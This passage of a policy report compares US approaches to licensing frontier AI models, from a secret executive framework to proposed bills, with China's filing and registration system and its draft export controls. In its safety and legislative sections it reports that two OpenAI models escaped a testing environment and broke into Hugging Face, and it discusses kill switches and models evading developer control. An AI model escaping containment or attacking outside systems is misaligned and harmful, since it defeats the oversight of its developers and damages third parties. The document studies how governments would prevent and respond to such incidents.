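| Did the developer wait for an answer? | Only after the forced shutdown | Yes, for about two weeks | Officials have cleared partners, but any delay is unknown |
| Did officials influence who got access? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
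| What happened to a developer that refused? | It lost the right to serve foreign users and shut the models down | No refusal | No publicly known refusal |

The launch of GPT-5.6 fits the definition best. OpenAI had planned a public release and said it regretted the delay, so it probably did not wait mainly for its own benefit. Two weeks earlier, it had seen what happened to a competitor that reportedly refused a similar request. The evidence on the framework since August is weaker. A clear test would be whether a developer could release a covered model without submitting it and suffer no penalty. For now, the United States appears to have a de facto license for closed frontier models from its largest developers, while developers of open models can still publish without asking for approval.

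### Statutory authority, reasons and appeal

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't create a licensing requirement for companies without a statute behind it. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that Order 14409 invokes no particular statute, and predicts that courts would quickly block a mandatory system built on it. The government's power to compel companies therefore depends on other laws, mainly export law.

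Whether export law reaches this far is disputed. A foreign user of Fable gets answers to requests, but the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Export rules restrict the "release" of sensitive technology to foreigners, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that giving someone access to a model does not count as a release. A user could train an imitation on many of the model's answers, a method called distillation. The essay argues that a buyer of ordinary software could also work out its secrets with enough effort, and that this possibility does not make the software a controlled release.

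Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible, though the facts were murky. He has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a restricted item. The Harvard essay replies that the letter named two models but no restricted item or particular answers. This is a good objection to the June letter, but Commerce could write the next one differently. It could also start enforcing a 2025 rule, still in the regulations, that requires a license to export the weights of advanced closed models.

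The lack of stated reasons is a separate problem, because a company can't show that officials made a mistake if it doesn't know what they found. Customers are in a worse position. In a sworn statement that Protect Democracy (2026) filed with its lawsuit, an executive of Legion LegalTech, which builds its products on AI models, complained that the government had suspended the models without giving notice, publishing criteria or providing a process for restoring them. Legion sued the government on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, making a ruling on them less likely.

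Informal requests, such as the one to OpenAI, are even harder to challenge in court. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes giving developers written reasons, redacted only to protect real secrets, and an appeal to a different authority. She would also let a model go ahead when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This is a form of deemed approval, but if Congress has created a suitable power, the option to invoke it reduces the risk that a dangerous model gets through unexamined.

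### Whether model weights are protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to speak. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

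Researchers publish weights partly so that others can study them, as they do with papers and code. But weights come out of a training process, while programmers write code that other people can read, and hardly anyone reads billions of numbers to learn an idea. People mostly use weights to run a model. The case for protecting them as speech is therefore weaker than it is for a paper or code that explains how to train a model, or for the articles and programs that people create with a model's help.

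Even if weights are speech, courts might uphold a licensing requirement with the right procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the US Supreme Court required that a censor decide quickly, go to court to justify a ban and carry the burden of proof there. The 2026 framework has a nominal time limit but no known equivalent of the other two requirements.

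Courts may not apply this test soon, because the speech argument is strongest for developers who want to publish their weights, and the framework does not restrict them. The June letter restricted the use of a service and did not stop anyone from publishing. A demand about political content would be a clearer violation. The Center for American Progress worries that the administration could secretly make such demands a condition of release. It cites an earlier executive order against "woke AI" but offers no evidence that the administration has made such demands.

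### Effects on safety oversight

The government now sees some frontier models before their first outside customers do, and it has shown it can take a model off the market within hours. Early access for trusted partners can also give the operators of hospitals, banks and utilities time to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tools. In July the administration launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where agencies and AI companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, which helps them use the extra time that a delay provides. But the program depends on legal protections for companies that share information. When these were due to expire in September, a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them.

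Early access has not yet produced a predictable standard. According to CEPA, a think tank, both the US and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Days later, the Commerce Department forced it off the market. Either the review missed something important or officials changed their view of how much risk was acceptable. Without a published threshold, Anthropic's competitors and the public can't tell which, so they can't learn much from the case. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) also criticizes the lack of proportionate remedies. For a limited flaw, officials could require a repair by a fixed date or restrict only the risky functions.

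The order's tests cover only cyber capabilities. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that two days before the June letter, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing for biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as well. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking might never qualify as covered. The framework reportedly refers to national security more broadly, which might close this gap, but nobody outside the process can check because it is unpublished.

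A review before release also does not cover accidents during development. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days, according to an analysis Mitchell cites. The exemption for open models is another gap, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

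The public now gets less information about AI models, even though officials get more. The government's testing body, CAISI, used to publish assessments of AI models. De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told it to stop within days of the June order. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring the center more influence and money, but critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress its findings.

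The secrecy also makes political misuse harder to detect. When Commerce sent the June letter, the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and in March a court blocked parts of the government's action. This history does not show that the letter was retaliation, and the reported safeguard failure is another possible explanation. But the same officials could delay one company's model and clear a competitor's without publishing a reason for either decision. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that grants its own party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other party. Nobody has reported such a case, but the list of trusted partners is secret under the current rules, so the public could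 not check it for one.

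## How proposed US laws would design a license: thresholds, testers, deadlines and the power to block

Congress could replace the secret framework with a statute that names who decides, sets deadlines and gives developers a way to appeal. Members have proposed several such laws, but none had passed by early December 2026. Three of the bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block a dangerous one (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The proposals differ on what needs a license, who runs the tests, what happens if the government misses a deadline, and how much evidence it needs to block a model.

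In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that an independent body license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would instead have required developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

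The main proposals of 2026 stood as follows in early December.

| Proposal | What needs permission | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Each advanced model, before release | Independent verification organizations | Commerce Department | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Each frontier model must meet federal standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft in the House |
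| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The auditor | Independent verification organizations | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | H.R. 9925, in committee; revision announced in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing | Nobody | Homeland Security, after an incident | H.R. 9917, in committee |
| National AI Charter Act | The company, and high-risk systems before release | A new federal authority | Federal officials, by refusing approval | Published framework, not introduced |
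| Anthropic's draft bill | Nothing | Evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge | Company proposal |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Nothing, but a federal test comes before release | CAISI | Not CAISI | Company proposal |

### What needs the license

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would license advanced models by requiring developers to get approval before releasing them. Hashim and colleagues regard this as, in effect, a formal version of the Trump administration's current practice. A developer that now waits for an informal signal would be legally required to wait for approval, and could probably challenge the decision in court.

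Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would license AI companies. A company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its right to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies would need reapproval every ten years, and executives would have to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

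Congress is an odd choice of licensing authority because it has no staff to examine models, and a vote on a single company invites lobbying over matters unrelated to safety. Ten years is also a long time in AI, so a charter on its own would reveal little about the models a company is releasing now. The framework therefore adds a second license for high-risk systems. Before releasing one, a company would have to demonstrate its safety in an isolated government facility and get federal approval. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that trains its own models would need a charter.

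The *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would license auditors rather than require developers to get permission before a release. To get a license, these auditors, called independent verification organizations, would have to convince a new Under Secretary of Commerce that they are independent of the AI industry and that their testing methods are adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an auditor's license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe. The auditor could keep its license by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient repair that the developer failed to make.

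A licensed auditor would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The government would therefore deter carelessness mainly by threatening to revoke the license. That threat would work only if officials were willing to carry it out even though there may be few other auditors to take over the work.

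The bill also has a registration requirement that resembles a license. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to refuse it on safety grounds. The specific penalty for not having one on file is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI.

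### Which developers the thresholds catch

The FRONTIER Act sorts AI developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, is a frontier developer and must publish a report on each new model before or at release. A frontier developer counts as large if it had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit. The thresholds for a very large frontier developer are $5 billion in revenues and $10 billion in spending, and only these companies need a licensed auditor.

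Policy Gradients explains that an auditor checks whether a large developer complies with its own framework, whereas a licensed auditor judges whether a very large developer's safety practices are good enough. A large developer could therefore pass its audit by following a weak framework, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for every framework.

A company must meet both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on a powerful model, used it only for its own research and earned $20 million would stay in the lowest tier, so it would need no framework or auditor. It also wouldn't have to publish a report, since it had released nothing. The government would learn about the model only if something went wrong and the laboratory reported it.

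The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers achieve the same capabilities with less computation, as OpenAI's o1-mini suggested they could, Congress would have to pass another law to bring their models back under the rules.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, sets its thresholds in dollars. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers systems whose training would cost over $100 million in computing at US cloud prices. If the operator offers the system to others, the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the prior year. If cloud prices halved, a training run that would have cost $150 million would cost $75 million and no longer be covered, although the model would be just as capable. The revenue test has a more immediate problem,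 because a new model has no prior-year revenue and so would not be covered in its first months, when it may be least understood.

### Who runs the tests

The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against federal safety standards before the companies used them internally or released them. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills they compare, partly for this reason. Evaluators who work inside a company can see how a model behaves over months and don't depend on what the company chooses to send, but working so closely with the company increases the risk of regulatory capture.

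Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the NSA test models. The agency has deep expertise in computer security and can use classified information about attacks. It is less clearly suited to judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and because it works in secret, it would have difficulty showing the public that a test was fair.

The MONITOR and FRONTIER acts both rely on independent verification organizations. Private testers can pay higher salaries than the government and may change their methods faster. But under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the developer chooses the auditor and would normally pay for the work. Anthropic's draft bill, which the company circulated to lawmakers in confidence, would also let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly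 Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year. An agency could reduce this problem by assigning evaluators to companies and billing the companies.

Private testing would also need a market of assessors that barely exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's blueprint, observes that the plan assumes a system of private assessors built from scratch. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine.

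The FRONTIER Act's standard is whether a developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. This is close to a cost-benefit test, but the bill sets no values for either. Two competent auditors could agree on every test result and still reach different verdicts because one expected larger medical benefits from the model. Federal standards like those in the SAFE AI Act would make verdicts more consistent, if officials can write standards that stay relevant as models change.

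Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe its repairs, and the auditor another seven to judge whether they were adequate. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor who learned that an earlier favorable finding no longer held would have seven days to file a new report, and the Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time. These rules would provide a steady flow of information, but a company could still release a model between reports, before any auditor had examined it.

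### What happens if the government is late

OpenAI's blueprint would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before a model's release. CAISI couldn't block the model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by the deadline. The American AI Security Act also includes deemed approval, which treats a missed government deadline as approval. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that OpenAI's requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity.

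How many models an agency can test before a deadline depends heavily on its staffing. For example, if an agency has five test teams, each team needs 30 days to test one model, and the deadline is also 30 days, the agency can test only five of eight models submitted on the same day. The other three go ahead untested. This example is invented, and different assumptions would change the result a good deal.

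| Test teams | Days per test | Deadline | Tested in time | Released untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 30 days | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 30 | 30 days | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 30 days | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 45 | 30 days | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 30 | 60 days | 8 | 0 |

If a thorough test takes 45 days and the law allows 30, more staff will help only if they can make each test faster. Otherwise, the agency would have to choose between a shallow test and no test. Its published record could look excellent either way, with every deadline met or every late application approved.

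A longer deadline helps if submissions come in bursts. Suppose developers submit eight models in one month and two in the next, an average of five a month, which the five teams can handle. With a 30-day deadline, three of the ten still go untested, because their deadline passes before the teams have spare time in the second month. With 60 days, the agency can test all ten. But if eight models arrive every month, the longer deadline only delays the shortfall. The backlog grows, and from the fourth month three models a month again go ahead untested.

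Late reviews also make a good test less effective. If a test detects 80% of dangerous models but the agency has time to test only five in eight, chosen at random, the overall chance of detecting a dangerous model falls to 50%. An agency can do better by testing the riskiest models first, if the applications show which those are. A developer who hoped to avoid a test could submit in a busy month.

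Under a license without deemed approval, as in the MONITOR Act, the three leftover models would wait. At eight submissions a month, the queue would reach 36 models after a year, and a new applicant would wait over seven months for a test to begin. Developers and customers who wanted the models would then press for looser rules. Under deemed approval, hardly anyone would complain, because the people exposed to an untested model would not know it was untested.

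The law could limit this risk without making developers wait indefinitely. The EU's Services Directive allows one extension, and the law could do the same for a model that had shown warning signs. It could also require the agency to publish how many models had passed by default, so that Congress would know when the testers needed more money. CAISI's budget is only $10 million, which is a reason to settle these rules before the deadline takes effect.

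### Who can stop a model, and on what showing

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the bill, such as help with a biological or cyber weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack, or escape from human control.

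The threshold applies to a "single incident," so if criminals used a model for twenty separate attacks that each did $100 million in damage, none would reach it, even though the total would be $2 billion. Officials might argue, however, that a coordinated campaign was one incident.

The Secretary could act in two steps. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide and bears the burden of showing adequate evidence. A final order needs written findings, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only on fresh findings. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful ones can lead to prison.

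A developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. If the provisional order lapsed after 45 days with no final order, a court might never rule on whether the evidence justified it. The Secretary could not issue another on the same facts, which limits the potential for abuse, but a 45-day suspension could still be very costly for a company whose rivals had just released similar models.

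The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes section 8 as the only means for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the government had sent its June 12 letter to Anthropic because of such a risk, this clause would have barred the letter. But the clause covers only actions based substantially on that kind of risk. Read literally, it leaves officials with a lesser concern free to use export law, which would give the developer fewer safeguards than in a true emergency.

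Anthropic's draft sets a similar threshold for harm but would have a federal judge decide whether to block a model. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The government could block the model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A judge would be harder for the White House to pressure than a cabinet secretary, and the government would have to show its evidence. But going to court takes time, and the model could spread in the meantime. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

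Imminent danger is hardest to prove for models nobody has used yet. An official must usually point to something that has already gone wrong or to an alarming test result. A licensing law such as the MONITOR Act avoids this problem by requiring approval before release, so a model stays unreleased when the evidence is uncertain, whereas under an emergency power it stays available. A statute could require modest evidence for a short delay and stronger evidence for a long suspension, and the FRONTIER Act partly does this with its two kinds of order.

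The AI Kill Switch Act would require operators to keep the ability to shut their systems down. After a covered incident, an operator would have 15 days to report it to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Broadband Breakfast, the department would consult Commerce and intelligence officials, and could then make the operator slow the system down or turn it off. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for an operator that disobeyed an emergency order. This power is easier to justify than one based on a forecast, because it responds to an incident that has already happened. However, the 15-day reporting deadline is slow, since a system can attack thousands of computers in an afternoon.

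### Use inside the company, and when duties begin

The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not have covered the breach that prompted it. In July, OpenAI's models, at least one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face during an internal security evaluation. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The FRONTIER Act would treat loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if it began in a test. The developer would have to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

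Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would also normally send Commerce a quarterly summary of the risks from using models internally. Licensed auditors would have to examine that use, and an emergency order could stop it, but none of these measures would require permission beforehand. The SAFE AI Act would go further by having models tested before internal use. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

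On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that goes beyond the company's October draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that it includes risk assessments before training or internal use, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait would address the danger of internal use before release, which a release license does not cover. It would be hard to enforce without someone inside the company, because using a model to write code for the next one looks much like any other programming.

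Many of these duties would begin late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would have no delay, but its audits would have to wait for licensed auditors. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have to hire an auditor within a year after an organization with room for a client first gets a license. The bill sets no deadline for issuing that license. Even if the rules came out on time and the first license followed the same day, auditing could start as late as 18 months after enactment. The agency could delay auditing indefinitely by licensing nobody.

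All these periods run from enactment, which may be some way off. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought its parent package might reach a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Trahan has since announced a revised version that would let states keep stricter laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends in January, after which any bill that hasn't passed will have to start again. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026).

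Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump has resisted rules that might slow the industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). If every member votes and every Democrat is in favor, overriding a veto would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three Commerce Department bills with sponsors from both parties, has one Republican sponsor so far.

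## Registration that works as approval: China's filing of AI services

Since 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to go through a procedure called filing (*beian*). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs it with its provincial offices. No Chinese law openly requires a license to release an AI model, and on paper filing only adds the service to an official list. But officials can withhold acceptance until the service satisfies them, and the company can't lawfully launch without that acceptance.

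### How filing became approval

China first required providers to file their algorithms in March 2022, under rules for systems that recommend content such as news and videos. Providers had to file within ten working days of starting a service, so they could launch without waiting for a response. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, refer to those rules and also require a security assessment.

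Officials then added a second, much harder procedure for public generative AI services, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers. The procedure included direct tests of the model, which the regulations did not mention. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one lawyer said.

Scholars disagreed about how to classify the filing system. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies merely had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan thought the system was closer to licensing, because regulators withheld acceptance until they felt a model was safe. Later evidence favors Sheehan, at least for companies that offer their own models. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) classifies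 the Chinese system as approval before market entry and finds no explicit legal basis for its rounds of consultation and testing. The full filing works as a license because the company has to wait for an answer.

### What a provider has to do

A company that has trained a model and wants to launch a chatbot in China must first decide whether the service has "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization". The rules don't define these terms, but Pi and colleagues report that in practice they cover all public-facing AI services, including foreign ones.

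The company then makes two filings, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*. It submits the algorithm filing to the central CAC through an online portal. In it, the company names the employee responsible for the algorithm, assesses the algorithm's security on an official template, and reports how users reach each function and how many use the product each month. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed considered this step largely a formality.

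The generative AI filing goes through the provincial office and takes more work. The company submits its rules for labeling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also creates accounts so that officials, or outside agencies working for them, can test the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 registry records, estimates that the process typically takes two to five months.

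Once officials accept the filing, the company gets a number that it must display with the product. Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China* reports that Apple reached this stage on July 8, 2026, for AI features on its devices.

Officials can block a service by withholding acceptance of its filing instead of formally rejecting it, which leaves the company without a clear decision to challenge. If the company launches anyway, it risks a forced takedown, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible. Some app stores also refuse new apps that have no filing number. Shenzhen rewards compliance, offering up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

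Enforcement has become stricter. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗*, a legal guide from August 2026, describes a national campaign that began in April and made missing filings a priority. In its first phase, officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products for various violations.

### The test questions and pass marks

The main benchmark for filing is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of it. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but Pi and colleagues say it serves as the benchmark in practice.

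The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern political or otherwise prohibited content, such as incitement to subvert the state, and nine concern discrimination. Five cover commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and seven cover harm to other people's rights, including privacy and health. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

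The company builds its own banks of test questions and must update them at least monthly. The website Tech Jack Solutions gives the pass marks for the two refusal tests, each of which uses a sample of 300 questions.

| What the test checks | Minimum material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| The model's answers | Bank of 2,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
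| Questions the model must refuse | Bank of 500 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | Bank of 500 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. Its question bank must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects.

The 90% mark is an average, so it can hide a serious weakness. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, which is 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank. A model could fail all 50 questions on one risk and still score 97.5% by passing the rest. A 90% pass rate may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but it would be far too low for questions about making a pathogen.

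### Prohibited content and dangerous capabilities

None of the 31 risks specifically covers cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over a model, though some of the broader ones could overlap with them. If a model wrote working malware on request, for example, an examiner might count the answer as illegal content or a danger to national security. But the examiner would be judging a single answer. The test doesn't measure whether the model could break into a network over several days, or how much it would help an amateur do so.

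The required mix of questions also emphasizes speech. The minimums for individual risks add up to 1,130 questions, 850 of them about political, prohibited or discriminatory content. The insiders Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content would be central to the officials' own tests too. Officials may test for other dangers, but they don't publish what they test. Pi and colleagues also doubt that the authorities can fully verify the detailed documents they receive.

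Reporting after launch has a similar emphasis. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes official guidance from September 2025 on generative AI emergencies. The guidance gives grave violations of "core socialist values" and large data leaks as examples of incidents serious enough to report. Providers should report them immediately if, for instance, they affect more than 10,000 users.

Chinese policy does address wider risks, but mostly in documents that impose no duty on developers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the national AI safety framework is not binding. The Cybersecurity Law, revised in October 2025, directs the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring but leaves the details open. Draft ethics rules from August 2025 come closer to addressing the problem of control. They would require experts to conduct a second review of research on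 certain highly autonomous decision systems during development. A comprehensive AI law has been on the government's legislative plan since 2023 but had not passed by October 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

### The lighter registration

By October 31, 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications or functions had completed a lighter procedure called registration (*dengji*). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that these figures are not counts of models or companies.

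Registration, which the local cyberspace office handles, is for products that directly use a model someone else has already filed. According to Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, registering normally avoids a full review of how the original developer trained the model and on what data. A company can write its own instructions for the model, or connect it to a collection of documents, and still qualify for registration. If it substantially retrains the model, it may need a full filing, but no published rule specifies how much retraining is too much. Companies have to classify their own products, and some get it wrong. Mondaq describes one that assumed its supplier's filing covered its app until local inspectors told it otherwise.

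Registration, the lighter route, is growing faster than filing. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 446 new filings and 330 new registrations for 2025, so registrations made up about 43% of new entries. In September and October 2026, there were 133 new filings and 224 new registrations, and registrations made up 63%.

Repeating the whole review for every app would waste effort, since the underlying model is the same. But unlike a full filing, registration does not include an examination of the model in its new setting. The original review covered the model in its developer's product, while the new app may give it private records or let it operate other software. The products registered in May and June 2026 included hospital assistants and an agent for Beijing's municipal hotline. A model that passed as a general chatbot could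 still make dangerous mistakes with a patient's medication, and the filing tests would not have looked for them. Local officials do learn from the registration who runs the app and which model it uses, which would help them trace affected products if the model proved faulty.

Some AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software, may be regulated even more lightly. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) describes an approach that relies on self-assessment, reporting and industry self-regulation in fields considered low-risk, such as entertainment and office work. An agent's field is an imperfect guide to its risk, because an office agent may have access to a company's email and files. A mandatory security standard for agents is in preparation.

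Model updates leave a larger gap in oversight than the lighter registration does. Qian found that the registry records model families, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. DeepSeek's first entry dates from June 2024, seven months before R1 made the company famous. Providers must report changes to their filed information within ten working days. The standard also calls for a new safety assessment after an important update, but providers do that assessment themselves. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 listed only one change to an existing filing. The authorities may follow some updates informally, but the registry gives little sign that they retest a new version before the public gets it.

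### Open weights, internal use and services abroad

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company doesn't have to file a model that only its own staff use, and neither does a laboratory whose research never reaches the public have to file. Qian notes that operations abroad also fall outside the registry. Under these rules, a developer could therefore use a powerful unreleased model to build its successor without notifying the CAC.

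As worded, the measures don't treat publishing a model's weights as providing a service, so they don't require a check before publication. The duty to file falls on whoever uses the weights to offer a service. A company that hosts an unfiled open model for the Chinese public normally needs a full filing, but someone who downloads the same model to a private computer doesn't. This affects people well beyond China, since Chinese models have many foreign users, partly because, as National Law Review suggests, the US government can't switch them off.

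### The 2026 export plan for the most capable models

In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that would apply to some open weights. The draft would add 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of technology whose export is either forbidden or requires a license. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the licensed items would include the weights and source code of any large model that meets one of three conditions:

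- It took at least 10^26 operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, use or safety.

No released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the compute threshold by October 20. The largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3, exceeded 2 trillion parameters. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion. The ranking condition is much vaguer because the draft names no ranking body.

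Unlike the filing standard, the draft export catalogue addresses cyber capabilities directly. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and require a license to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. In answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

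The proposed exceptions are broad. Developers who publish weights would get an automatic license, which the ministry says would let them export almost as soon as they report it. Technology that is already public would be exempt, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Foreigners could also keep using a restricted model over the internet, because the technology would stay in China. That exception makes sense if the goal is to protect trade secrets, but a foreign criminal could still misuse the model through its online service. Export controls would also not require any test before a model is released inside China.

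| Use of the model | Filing rules for AI services | Proposed export rules, if the model meets a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chatbot for the Chinese public | Full filing | Do not apply |
| Chinese app that calls a filed model | Lighter registration | Do not apply |
| Use only by the developer's staff in China | None | Do not apply |
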